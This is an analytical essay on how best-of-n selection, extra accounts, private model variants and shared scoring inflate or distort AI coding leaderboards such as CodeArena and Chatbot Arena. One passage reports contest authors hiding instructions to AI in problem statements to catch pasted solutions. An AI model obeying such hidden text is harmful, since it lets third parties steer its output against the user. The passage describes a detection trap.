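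A learned scoring function instead estimates how likely a program is to be correct without running it. Its errors can make selection worse than random choice. When Ma and colleagues used one on 64 recent Codeforces problems, the score was 39.7% with eight samples, the same as for random choice, but fell to 34.4% with 64 samples. A plausible reason is that a larger pool contains more wrong programs that the function overrates.

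Comparing programs in pairs worked much better for Samadi and colleagues. They took one program from each cluster and had the model judge it against programs from about ten other clusters. Submitting from the clusters with the most wins scored 446.75 points, nearly 150 more than random choice. To represent each cluster, they used the program with the longest written reasoning, which beat a random representative by 40 points. Reasoning length seems to help only among programs that behave alike, since choosing the programs with the longest reasoning from the whole pool scored only 277.36, below random choice.

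Some systems combine these methods. One from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab generates ten candidate repairs for each bug report, keeps the three that pass the most model-written tests, and then chooses among them through a further round of testing and reasoning.

Finally, an operator can check programs against a slow but reliable solution. Program B is too slow to submit, but its output is always right, so the operator can run it on many short lists of integers and compare its answers with those of the other samples. The comparison reveals A's error when a list contains only negative numbers.

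Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a selector on this principle in *ALGO*. It relies on brute-force programs, which try every possibility, being much easier to write than fast ones. On CodeContests, a set of Codeforces problems assembled for AlphaCode, ChatGPT wrote a correct brute-force program for 72% of the problems and a correct fast program for 7.9%.

One comparison tested three selectors on the same 1,000 Codex programs per problem. With one submission, random choice solved 0.7% of the problems, CodeT 2.1% and the brute-force check 5.6%. With 100 submissions, the figures were 7.5%, 9.9% and 11.1%, so the choice of selector mattered more with one submission than with 100. The brute-force check cannot detect programs that are too slow, because its inputs have to be small enough for the slow brute-force program to finish. An operator can find them by timing the candidates on a large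 input, which does not require knowing the right answer.

Recent systems still use the idea. *Solvita* (2026) has a model write an independent reference program and instructs it to put correctness first and keep the logic simple.

### OpenAI's system at the 2024 olympiad

A model's samples can contain much better solutions than a selector finds. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured this gap at the 2024 IOI, where the system o1-ioi competed live under the contestants' rules. It had ten hours to solve six problems and could make up to 50 submissions for each. The IOI divides every problem into separately marked subtasks.

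The system worked in four stages:

1. For each subtask, it generated 10,000 programs (one passage in the paper has 10,000 for each problem).
2. It wrote programs that produce random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. It kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, and clustered the samples by their outputs on 256 such inputs.
3. It scored the samples with a learned function and marked them down for errors on the generated inputs or the public tests. A cluster's score was the average of its samples, less a penalty for each program already submitted from it. OpenAI had tuned the weights by simulating earlier olympiads.
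4. It submitted programs from the best clusters, starting with the hardest subtask and taking the subtasks in turn.

The results, out of 600 points, were:

| Submissions allowed per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | At random (average) | 156 |
| 50 | With the selector | 213 |
| 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |

The 213 points put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile, while the 362.14 points from unrestricted submission would have been just enough for a gold medal. Selection added 57 points, about 28% of what unrestricted submission would have added. For Codex on APPS, selecting with the public examples achieved a much larger share of the possible gain, so a submission limit lowers a solver's score more when its selector cannot identify correct programs.

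Even the 57 points depended partly on the judge's feedback. Once a submission had solved a subtask, the system stopped working on that subtask. It also used the accepted solution to discard programs for harder subtasks. If a harder subtask included every case of the solved one, a program whose outputs on those cases disagreed with the accepted solution was almost certainly wrong. Neither step is possible with a single submission. The system in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also submits in rounds, but it chooses all the programs for a round before it sees that round's feedback.

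OpenAI also tested o1-ioi on simulated Codeforces contests. Its rating was 1807 without a selector, 2092 when it discarded programs that failed the public tests, and 2214 with the full procedure. Discarding those programs, the simplest selector, accounted for 70% of the gain.

OpenAI then tried o3, a later and stronger model, on the same olympiad problems. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64 points, and OpenAI concludes that training had made the hand-built procedure unnecessary. The result is strong evidence for this, but it does not show whether choosing by computation helped, because OpenAI's main results include no score for 50 randomly chosen o3 programs. Samadi and colleagues found that a similar rule did worse than random choice.

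According to OpenAI, o3 had learned to do some of the selecting itself. For problems whose answers are hard to check, it often wrote a brute-force program while reasoning and compared that program's outputs with those of a faster one before answering. In the paper's example, it ran both programs on random strings of up to four letters.

### Separating selection from extra submissions

An appendix to the same paper gives data for comparing selection directly with repeated submission. It covers 102 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, with 1,162 samples from o3 for each problem. For every problem, OpenAI reports how many samples were correct, the chance that at least one of ten random samples would pass, whether any of ten selected submissions passed, and how many submissions failed before one passed.

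That column's heading is unclear about whether the submissions were random or selected, but the numbers fit only selected ones. On problem 1916E, only 6 of the 1,162 samples were correct. In a random order, about 165 wrong programs would come before the first correct one on average, yet the column shows no failures. The selector had put a correct program first, which had about a 1 in 194 chance of happening at random.

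Four pass rates follow from the table. They are a calculation from OpenAI's data, and the paper does not report them itself:

| | One submission | Ten submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 44.7% | 60.6% |
| Selected samples | 60.8% | 71.6% |

Of the 118,524 samples, 53,019 (44.7%) were correct. Submitting ten random samples per problem would solve 61.77 of the 102 problems on average, or 60.6%. The selector's first submission passed on 62 problems, and at least one of its first ten passed on 73. The count of 62 includes only problems marked as solved, because the table also shows zero failed submissions for problems that o3 never solved.

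Selection and repeated submission each add about 16 points on their own. Together they add only 27, because they partly help with the same problems. CodeArena's rule would forbid the ten random submissions but allow the one selected submission, which scores the same.

The ten random submissions need ten samples per problem, while the selected submission drew on 1,162. Without the rule, an operator could get the 16 points with less than a hundredth of the sampling. The rule makes a higher score more expensive, so it offers some protection against operators with little money but very little against a large company.

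The table also shows seven problems where the selector's first submission passed even though fewer than 5% of the samples were correct. Submitting one random sample for each of these problems would have solved 0.16 of them on average. But the selector also made mistakes on easier problems, such as 1984E, where its first choice was wrong even though 73% of the samples were correct.

For 23 of the 102 problems, none of the 1,162 samples was correct, so choosing among these samples could have solved at most 79 problems (77.5%). The first submission solved 62 of those 79, and the first ten solved 73. The other six each had between one and seven correct samples.

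These proportions come from one model and one selector. OpenAI trained its own scoring function, and an outside operator might not have one as good. With 64 samples from Qwen3-235B, a selector trained by Ma and colleagues added 7.6 to 11.5 points on five problem sets, compared with 16 for o3.

### Whether a selected score is inflated

The previous section defined a score from repeated submission as inflated when someone presents it as a one-try score. A best-of-n score does come from one try at the hidden tests. The selector uses only the problem statement and any tests the operator can make from it, so the whole system, unlike a solver that relies on repeated verdicts, should do as well on a similar new problem that has no judge.

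People also select before they submit. Li and colleagues point out that contestants often run, debug and correct a program many times on the public examples before submitting it. A rule that made a model submit its first draft would forbid something every human contestant can do.

But a leaderboard usually lists models, and a score achieved by choosing among samples depends on more than the model. Two operators could enter o3 on CodeArena under the same rule, one with a single sample per problem and the other with 1,162. On OpenAI's problems they would score 44.7% and 60.8%. That gap is about as large as the one between first and third place on CodeArena's 2024 leaderboard. A reader who chose a model by its position and then asked it for one program would get the lower success rate.

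A selected score is therefore legitimate for the combination of model, number of samples and selector that produced it. It becomes inflated when a ranking attributes it to the model alone, or lists it beside single-sample scores without noting the difference. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues call both 47.0% and 65.8% "pass@1", and explain that the higher figure uses 100 samples. Copying only the label and the higher number into a leaderboard would overstate the Codex model's one-sample score by 18.8 points.

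Selection is not legitimate if the selector has the hidden tests, which CodeArena makes public. The score would then equal pass@n, as if the operator had submitted every sample, but the judge's records would show only one submission per problem.

### What a score needs beside it

To interpret a one-submission score, a reader needs to know how many samples the operator generated and how the selector chose among them. The most useful addition is the same model's score with one sample and no selection. All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports scores with and without selection for its programming agent, OpenHands, on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The agent fixed 60.6% of the bugs with one attempt at each, and 66.4% when a learned scoring function chose among five attempts.

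Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* separates its scores by number of attempts, reporting 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. It adds that Verdent did not generate several candidates and choose among them. Readers can therefore compare the 76.1% with OpenHands' 60.6%, at least in terms of the number of attempts. Both companies were reporting on their own products.

OpenAI was less clear about o3. In the main text of its paper, it gives a Codeforces rating of 2724 and says that o3 does not depend on coding-specific strategies designed by people. It discloses only in the appendix that the rating was obtained with a learned scoring function, 1,162 samples per problem and up to ten submissions. The two statements are compatible because a learned function is not a hand-built strategy, but a reader of the main text would probably suppose that o3 had written one program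 per problem.

The number of samples is still an incomplete measure, because a model can also select while it reasons. If o3 writes a fast program and a brute-force one, compares them, corrects the fast one and then answers, an operator would naturally report one sample. This selection would still be possible if CodeArena called the model itself, as it does for prompt submissions. The total amount of text a model generates, usually counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), accounts for both repeated sampling and selection during reasoning.

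That total should include the computation used to choose the submission. Samadi and colleagues generated about 7.3 billion tokens to write their 5,000 programs per subtask and another 7.3 billion to compare them, so counting only the sampling would have missed half the computation. They note that OpenAI had not disclosed the method or computation behind its result at the 2025 olympiad.

Tools also matter, because a model that can run code can test its programs before it answers instead of only reasoning about them. For their own runs on CodeArena, Du and colleagues report the prompt and, for the open models, the temperature. Other users don't have to provide such details with their entries.

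Time limits can also change a ranking. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Its *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes a case from September 2025 in which the company OpenBlock Labs submitted results that seemed to put its agent, OB-1, in first place. The organisers then noticed that the company had set a 30-minute limit for every task, although most tasks allow five minutes. The change gave OB-1 more time on 75 tasks, less on three and the same on two.

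The organisers removed the score, said they believed the company had acted in good faith, and asked it to run the agent again. OB-1 regained first place the next day with the correct limits, which showed that its position had not depended on the extra time. Terminal-Bench clarified its instructions, wrote a checklist for approving submissions, and announced plans for an optional check of results that others can reproduce.

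However, a time limit would have little effect on best-of-n selection, because an operator with enough computers can generate all the samples at once. OpenAI estimates that on a very large cluster, choosing among o3's programs would take only slightly longer than generating the slowest sample. An equal time limit therefore still favours the operator with more hardware. To make conditions equal, a platform has to limit or record computation separately.

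Disclosing a change in test conditions does not make old and new results comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major change in February 2026 to the software around the models, the environments they work in and the number of tokens they may use. Scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number, reran key models, and now shows only results from the new version onwards by default. Without the version number, a reader could have attributed the higher scores to better models rather than more generous conditions.

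## Accounts, and what happens when one solver has several

Online judges count submissions by account. CodeArena's rule therefore limits a model to one attempt per problem only if the model has a single account and its operator has disclosed that it is a model.

### When two entries are the same solver

Du and colleagues mostly avoided this problem on the 2024 leaderboard because they registered the accounts themselves and gave every model the same prompt. Each version of a model, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, had its own entry. The paper has no rule for entries from outside operators, who could reasonably disagree about what counts as one solver.

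A new version of a model is a different solver, since it may behave differently from the old one and users can choose between them. But a developer can save dozens of slightly different copies of a model during training and call each one a version. A platform could discourage this by registering only versions that the public can use.

A changed prompt or temperature should not count as a new solver. If it did, an operator could get another try by changing one word of the prompt or raising the temperature from 0.70 to 0.71. This rule is harsh on an operator whose model failed because of a badly worded prompt. The platform could let that operator run the model again, as long as it kept showing the first result beside the second.

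The same model inside a different agent program (software that lets a model run code, read files and revise its work) is harder to classify, because the program can greatly change the score. Reiter (2025) describes a dispute over OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified. Alejandro Cuadron ran o1 on the benchmark himself and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter attributes the difference to changes OpenAI had made to the test, which he thinks were perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless. If a leaderboard ranks whole systems, each combination of model and agent program can have its own account. If it ranks models, all agent programs using the same model should share one account, because otherwise a developer could write ten trivial agent programs and get ten tries.

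Two firms may host the same open model and each submit it once. Both firms have followed the rule, but the model has had two tries at every problem. This does no harm if both results are published, because their average is a better estimate of the model's ability than either result alone. It does cause harm if someone combines the two accounts' successes or reports only the higher score.

### How several accounts defeat the cap

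Suppose an operator opens k accounts for one model and submits a newly written program from each. If a problem counts as solved when any account solves it, the score is again pass@k.

Alternatively, the operator can treat each account as a separate run and publish only the best one. If the runs are independent and their scores roughly follow a bell curve, the expected best score is above the model's average by 0.56 standard deviations of the run scores with two accounts, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred.

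Take the earlier example of a model with a 0.9 chance on half the problems and a 0.1 chance on the rest, and suppose there are 256 problems. Each problem contributes p(1 − p) = 0.09 to the variance, so the standard deviation is √(256 × 0.09) = 4.8 problems, or about 1.9 percentage points. The two methods give these results:

| Accounts | Problems solved by at least one account | Expected score of the best account |
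|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 59% | 51.1% |
| 5 | 70.5% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 52.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 54.7% |

Publishing only the best account's score adds far less, but it is harder to notice because the score comes from a real run with one submission per problem. A few points can also change a ranking. On CodeArena's 2024 leaderboard, the top two models' pass rates were only 1.6 points apart. In this example, using ten accounts adds 2.9 points, all from luck, since every account runs the same model.

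Although a leaderboard scores each account separately, an operator with ten accounts can concentrate the successes in one of them. For each problem, nine accounts each try a different program. If one passes, the operator submits the same program from the tenth account, and if none does, the tenth account tries a new one. The tenth account then has the pass rate in the middle column, with one submission per problem on its record. Its pass rate could be higher still if the operator used each verdict to improve the next program.

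People already use second accounts to test their programs. Alexe1900 (2025), in *Alt accounts found in latest round*, complained that Codeforces contestants can test programs on a second account and submit only the correct one from their main account. Codeforces allows multiple submissions but penalises wrong ones, so the penalties fall on the second account.

### The 2015 ImageNet case

The best-documented case of a team using many accounts to get around a limit comes from image recognition. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) ran a server that scored programs on test images and allowed two submissions a week. On 19 May 2015, ILSVRC (2015) announced that one group had exceeded the limit "by creating and using multiple ImageNet accounts".

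On 2 June, a second notice from ILSVRC (2015) identified the group as a team from Baidu, the Chinese technology company. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions. The limit would have allowed about 48 in that time. More than 40 of the submissions fell within five days in March.

The organisers gave two reasons why this mattered. A team that tests many slightly different programs can pick the one that happens to score best, which they thought gave "a small but potentially significant advantage". It can also use the test results to decide which methods to develop further, though those decisions should be based only on the training and validation data. A developer who runs an unchanged model on ten CodeArena accounts doesn't get the second advantage, but one who used the verdicts to adjust the model between accounts would.

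A small advantage could have decided the ranking. According to The Register (2015), Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. Nobody has shown how much of Baidu's lead came from the extra submissions, and the organisers said only that the results might not be directly comparable with other teams' results.

They asked the team not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. Ren Wu, who signed the team's reply, apologised for what he called a mistake and acknowledged about 200 submissions during the project. AIwire (2015) reported that Baidu later dismissed him after an internal inquiry. Wu told the outlet that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless".

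The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May, more than five months after they began. By then the team had published its results in a paper.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers don't need secret accounts if a platform lets them test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's ranking of language models. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. The paper reports 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten.

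As with the best of m accounts, the highest of several ratings is too high on average, because each rating is an estimate with random error. The paper is less clear about the size of the effect. In one passage about its simulation, 10 variants add about 100 points, while in another, 20 variants add about 50.

Singh and colleagues also ran two tests on the site itself. In one, they submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. In the other, two variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

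LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It says the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between models and had nothing to do with real ratings. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. LMArena also pointed out that the ratings of the two identical models had overlapping margins of error.

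LMArena is right that the gap between the identical models could be chance. Their margins were about 21 points either way, and if these are the usual 95% margins, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this does not answer the argument, because a developer who publishes the higher rating exploits these chance differences. With margins that wide, choosing the higher-rated of two identical models adds about 6 points on average. LMArena's smaller figure assumes many votes, which make each rating more precise.

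LMArena also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence when the variants really differ. The 38-point gap between the two variants of the larger model is harder to explain by chance, and if the higher-rated one really was better, users gain when the company releases it. The defence does not apply to an operator who runs the same model on ten accounts and publishes the best result.

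The two sides also disagreed about fairness between companies. Singh and colleagues believe only some developers knew they could test several variants, since they saw no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena replied that any provider could do so and that its policy had been public since March 2024. But it also promised that a future version of the policy would state this explicitly, which suggests that the existing version did not make it clear.

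Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each provider to a fixed number of private variants, for example three at a time. LMArena chose a milder remedy. Under its *Leaderboard Policy*, if a provider tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's rating is "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 new votes.

A model account on CodeArena that passes a problem by luck keeps the success, because the rule forbids a second try that might fail. New votes would not correct this, and only new problems could reduce the effect of luck on its score. Publishing every result would work on both platforms, since readers could then average all ten accounts' scores.

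With private testing, the published model may also differ from the one that earned the score. LMArena acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its policy. The April 2026 version requires providers to confirm in writing that the model they test is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

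### AI-written code on human accounts

In all of these cases, developers had openly entered their models. An operator can avoid CodeArena's cap more easily by registering as a person, because human accounts have unlimited tries. Du and colleagues do not describe any check that the holder of a human account wrote the programs submitted from it. A script can submit a model's programs from a human account just as it can from a model account.

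The score would then appear under a person's name, which is of little use to a company that wants to advertise its model. But if the same operator also held a model account, it could try programs on the human account until one passed, then submit that program from the model account. This would give the model any number of tries. On CodeArena an operator could get the same result by downloading the public tests, so this loophole matters more on a judge that keeps its tests secret.

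No published reports describe undeclared AI on CodeArena's human accounts, but Codeforces users have complained about such accounts since at least September 2025. That month, *Something Strange Happening On Codeforces* (drmr, 2025) described accounts with random names that worked through recent problems one by one, each submitting similar Python code about every two minutes.

By November, users were complaining about delays. RDFZchenyy (2025), in *PLEASE BAN THE BOT*, wrote that the wait for a verdict had grown from about 5 minutes to more than 20 within days. Later that month, ink65536 (2025), in *New bot types on CF*, listed an account that had made more than 60 submissions in 20 minutes, and wrote that the bots' creators registered accounts with temporary email addresses. In May 2026, sc3developer (2026), in *This is fine*, reported that hundreds of automated accounts were blocking the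 queue again.

These are complaints from users, who judged mainly by account names, pace and coding style. The strongest evidence that AI wrote some of the code comes from Sul_A., who found two accounts whose programs contained identifiers from ChatGPT conversations. It is much less certain who ran the accounts. Hoks_ blamed large companies that were training models, but the thread contains no proof. Sul_A. also considered sabotage, tests of different models, and a scheme to sell accounts with long lists of solved problems.

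The complaints are still good evidence that one organisation or person can run many accounts on a large judge for months, but they don't show that anyone used the accounts to raise a model's published score.

### What Codeforces, LeetCode and AtCoder forbid

Codeforces has separate rules on AI and on multiple accounts. Its founder announced the AI rule in September 2024 in *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (MikeMirzayanov, 2024). During contests, participants may use AI to translate problem statements and for minor code completion, but not to find the main idea of a solution or to fix a program after a failed verdict. Outside contests, they may use AI freely. The automated accounts that solve old problems therefore don't break the AI rule, but they do break the rule on accounts if one person holds several.

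That rule allows each person one account. Around New Year 2024, MikeMirzayanov banned the second account of a contestant who, according to commenters, had two in the top ten. He admitted that the rule is difficult to enforce "in almost all cases", and offered to deal manually with duplicates among roughly the top 50. Several commenters said people open second accounts to enter a contest without risking their rating. They suggested letting people enter unrated, as AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, does.

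LeetCode's *New Contest Rule* (2020, updated September 2024) bans code generation tools during contests and forbids one user from submitting through several accounts. It also forbids several accounts from submitting similar code for the same problem, which would cover an operator who tests a program on one account and submits it from another. A first violation brings a one-month ban and a score of zero, and a second brings permanent deactivation.

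AtCoder's rules are the most detailed. Its *Terms of Use*, revised in June 2026, allow each member one account and forbid sharing or lending it, although AtCoder can approve exceptions. AtCoder has banned all generative AI in its main algorithm contests, except for translating the problem. The ban covers people who enter unrated, but not practice on past problems.

AtCoder also holds heuristic contests, in which programs compete for the highest score on problems where a perfect solution is usually impractical. For these contests, AtCoder first tried to restrict best-of-n selection instead of banning AI. Its 2025 *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* forbade contestants from using scripts to generate large numbers of programs automatically, because AtCoder was concerned that computing resources would decide the results with little human involvement. CodeArena has no such restriction.

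This approach lasted about a year. In July 2026, AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* reported that some ordinary chat services now ran tests and repeatedly improved their programs without being asked. A contestant could therefore break the rule without knowing it. The following month, AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* announced a ban on AI in short heuristic contests, except for translation and a few named code-completion tools. For long contests, AtCoder plans a Human Only division and a With AI division.

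The divisions would separate people from AI, as CodeArena's two kinds of account do, but people using AI would compete in the AI division. AtCoder may eventually provide its own AI service with a fixed credit limit and allow no other. That would limit how much computation each contestant could use, however many programs the AI wrote.

### Registration, identity checks and detection

A platform can try to limit each solver to one account by registering models itself. This works best when the platform also runs the model, as CodeArena does when a user submits a prompt, because the platform then knows which model wrote the program and can refuse a second account for it. If the operator runs the model, the platform has to rely on the operator's word or on a written confirmation like the one Arena requires.

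Some developers want credit for their results, so they have good reason to register openly. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, entered its ALE-Agent in an AtCoder heuristic contest under the account name fishylene, and the agent won. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* lists an AI agent from OpenAI as the opponent in a "Human vs. AI" exhibition match. But registration doesn't prevent other operators from presenting their models as human contestants.

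Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get. Codeforces users have often proposed phone verification, and a commenter on chenhongrui's post argued that cheaters would run out of phone numbers after two or three bans. Sunb1m replied to such proposals in general that disposable and virtual numbers make the check largely ineffective. In the Hoks_ thread, one user pointed out that a large company could have a few employees register. An identity check might deter a student from using a second account, but an operator needs only two accounts on a platform with CodeArena's rules.

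Even a perfect identity check would show only who holds an account, not who wrote the programs. A verified person can paste in a model's code, and two verified people can submit programs from the same model. The commenter on phone verification mentioned a stricter measure: an online regional round of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in India required contestants to record their screens. Recordings give some evidence of who did the work, but somebody has to watch them, and few people would accept being recorded for everyday practice.

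Hoks_ proposed that new users take part in one contest before they could submit freely. Commenters objected that a script could enter a contest and send one dummy program, while people in inconvenient time zones would have to stay up at night. Another user suggested selling AI companies a separate service at $1 for 20 submissions, with lower priority than human users. This would give companies an honest way to use the judge, but someone answered that companies wouldn't pay while the existing method was cheaper.

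Platforms look for cheating in the submitted programs and in how accounts behave. Under its September 2024 rule, Codeforces treats matching code from two contestants as evidence of cheating if the code was not already public. This could catch an operator who submits the same program from two accounts, but a model can easily rewrite the program before the second submission. When a user said that AI might write different code each time, MikeMirzayanov answered that online contests cannot enforce all their rules strictly.

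*The most annoying user of Codeforces in Tajikistan* (d1nOzavr1k, 2026) reports that some contest authors have also hidden instructions in problem statements telling any AI to use a particular variable name, then blocked users whose code contained it. This trap catches people who paste in the whole statement and submit the answer without reading it. An operator who knows about the trap can remove the hidden text.

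Behaviour such as constant rapid submission is easy to spot but also easy to change, since a script can wait between submissions. Relying on it can also lead to false accusations. A commenter in the Sul_A. thread said that one of the supposed bots was an account of Virtual Judge, a service that forwards its users' programs to other judges. Many people shared that account, so a limit of one submission per problem would have given them one try at each problem between them.

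Another user in the thread denied using automation and said he was a student who practised for hours. He pointed to the mistakes and retries in his programs as proof. A model that submits repeatedly and corrects its errors would leave a similar record. In *Enough Is Enough*, vn4k (2026) therefore proposed a system that would flag suspicious submissions after each contest but leave any ban to a human reviewer.

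## How one user's extra tries change everyone's points

On most leaderboards, extra tries change only the score of the user who makes them. On CodeArena, a user's Dynamic Points also depend on how many other users solved the same problems and how fast their programs ran. One user's extra tries can therefore lower the scores of users who submitted nothing new, which is why an attempt limit matters to every entrant.

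### How CodeArena calculates Dynamic Points

Dynamic Points have two parts. The Challenge Score divides a problem's basic score equally among the users who solved it:

Challenge Score = basic problem score / number of users who solved the problem

If only one model solves a 5-point problem, it gets all 5 points, but if ten models solve it, each gets 0.5. Du and colleagues wanted to measure difficulty by results because acceptance rates on CodeArena did not clearly differ between LeetCode's labeled difficulty levels.

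The Efficiency Score is a runtime percentile among the accepted solutions to a problem:

Efficiency Score = accepted solutions that ran no faster than the user's own / all accepted solutions

The user's own solution counts in both numbers, so the fastest program scores 1 and the slowest of ten scores 0.1. Du and colleagues run every program on identically configured Google Cloud machines to make the times comparable.

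A user's Dynamic Points are the sum of their solving and speed scores over all problems. If four models solve a 5-point problem, the third fastest gets 5/4 points for solving it and 2/4 for speed, a total of 1.75.

The March and July 2025 versions of the paper calculated the Challenge Score differently, as the basic score multiplied by (1 − acceptance rate). This formula contradicted the accompanying example, in which Du and colleagues gave the full 5 points to the only model that solved a problem. With ten users, the old formula would give that model 4.5 points, and if all ten solved the problem, each would get 0 points instead of 0.5. The October 2026 version corrected the formula.

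The correction also changes which submissions can affect other users' points. The earlier versions were unclear about whether the acceptance rate counted users or submissions. If it counted submissions, four accepted out of ten made a 5-point problem worth 3 points, and another 30 failed submissions from anyone would have raised that to 4.5. Under the current formula, only accepted submissions affect anyone's points.

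### Extra tries for one model and for all

Suppose ten models each have a 0.2 chance of solving a 5-point problem on any try. With one try each, about two models solve it and get 2.5 points apiece. With ten independent tries each, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, so about 8.9 models solve it and get 0.56 points apiece.

These figures are approximate because they divide 5 by the expected number of successful models, and the actual number varies. The exact average for a model that solves the problem is 2.23 points when each model gets one try and 0.56 when each gets ten.

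When everyone gets the extra tries, an average model gains very little, because the ten models are still dividing the same 5 points. The result is different if only model A gets ten tries. The table shows each model's average Challenge Score, with failures counted as zero:

| Tries allowed | Model A | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| One for every model | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ten for A, one for the others | 1.99 | 0.33 |
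| Ten for every model | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Model A's average points more than quadruple, and the other nine models lose about 27% of theirs, although their programs are unchanged and their pass rates stay at 20%. About 70% of A's gain consists of points the other models lose, and the rest comes from cases where no model would otherwise have solved the problem.

One model's extra tries can also reverse the order of two other models. Suppose only model X has solved a certain 5-point problem, while model Y has solved three other 5-point problems, earning 1 point for each because four more models also solved them. X leads Y by 5 to 3 on Challenge Score. If model Z then solves X's problem after twenty tries, X drops to 2.5 points and falls behind Y.

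In some security contests, a team's points also depend on how other teams do. *Scoring providers*, part of the documentation for the contest platform rCTF, describes a default method that lowers a challenge's value as more teams solve it. The sample challenge falls from 500 points to a minimum of 100, whereas a CodeArena problem has no minimum and its value can fall nearly to zero.

### Whether human solutions count

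If human solutions count in the formulas, people's unlimited tries can lower the models' scores.

Suppose two models solve a 5-point problem that 48 people also eventually solved. Each model earns 2.5 points if only models count and 0.1 if everyone does. If everyone had been limited to one submission and only 12 of the 48 people had succeeded, each model would have earned 0.36 points.

Both models lose the same amount on this problem, so their relative order doesn't change. But people choose which problems to work on, and a problem that is popular with them would lose value relative to one they ignore. If X is the only model to solve the popular problem, but 48 people also solve it, X gets 0.10 points. Two models that are the only solvers of an unpopular problem get 2.5 points each. If the scoring counted only models, X would get 5 points and be ahead of both.

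An operator could also use human accounts for sabotage. If its model failed a problem, the operator could register nine people, copy an accepted solution from CodeArena's public repository, and submit it from each account. A rival that had been the only solver would drop from 5 points to 0.5.

One person can change a model's Efficiency Score without additional accounts. Suppose a problem has five accepted solutions and a model's program is the second fastest. Its score is 0.8 because four of the five, counting itself, ran no faster than it did. If a person then submits five faster accepted versions, which could be nearly identical, that becomes four out of ten and the score falls to 0.4. Five slower versions would instead have raised the score to 0.9, so an operator with a human account could use this method to help its own model.

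This example assumes that every accepted version counts. If the formula took only each user's fastest program, the model would have dropped to 4/6, or 0.67. Du and colleagues use the same symbol for the users who solved a problem and for the accepted solutions, so the formula alone doesn't show whether it counts users or solutions. A caption in the October 2026 version more specifically describes the Efficiency Score as a percentile among "all accepted solutions to the problem on the platform". Read literally, that includes repeated versions and human solutions.

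It is unclear from the paper whether human solutions also count toward the Challenge Score. The formula counts "users", and Du and colleagues classify human programmers as Code Generators alongside the models. But they write in the abstract that the scores depend on "the holistic performance of all participating models", and their 5-point example includes only language models. The leaderboard lists no people, so it doesn't settle the question.

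The available code does not show how the platform counts solutions either. Du and colleagues host a small web front end for CodeArena on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Its file list contains one short program and a notebook but no separate scoring code. The program has tabs for problems, submissions and models but none for people, which is weak evidence that the front end was meant for comparing models.

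### What separate accounts add

With separate accounts for language models, CodeArena could divide the 5 points among those accounts only and calculate runtime percentiles from their programs alone. In the example with 48 people, each of the two models would get 2.5 points. Human accounts could still have their own ranking.

The platform could also adjust for people's extra tries when it counts how many solved a problem, for instance by counting only those whose first submission passed. Human results would still serve as a measure of difficulty, but later submissions would not reduce the models' points.

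Separating the accounts does not achieve any of this by itself. If the formula counts every account that solved the problem, it still divides the points by 50. The formula has to use the account type, and Du and colleagues don't give one that does.

If readers knew which accounts belonged to models, they could recalculate the scores from the public solutions. They would still miss a model on an undeclared human account, but its successes would no longer reduce the declared models' points.

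### The 2024 scores do not seem to be shared

The scores on CodeArena's July 2024 leaderboard are hard to reconcile with the shared formula. CodeLlama-7b, in last place, had 50.38 points for about 16 solved problems, an average of 3.15 per problem, while DeepSeek-Coder, in first place, averaged only 1.07. Since speed can add at most 1 point per problem, CodeLlama-7b would have needed at least 2.15 points per problem from its Challenge Scores. If problems were worth at most 5 points, it would typically have had to share each problem's points with only one or two other models. That is implausible for the weakest model, since the top two had solved about nine-tenths of all the problems.

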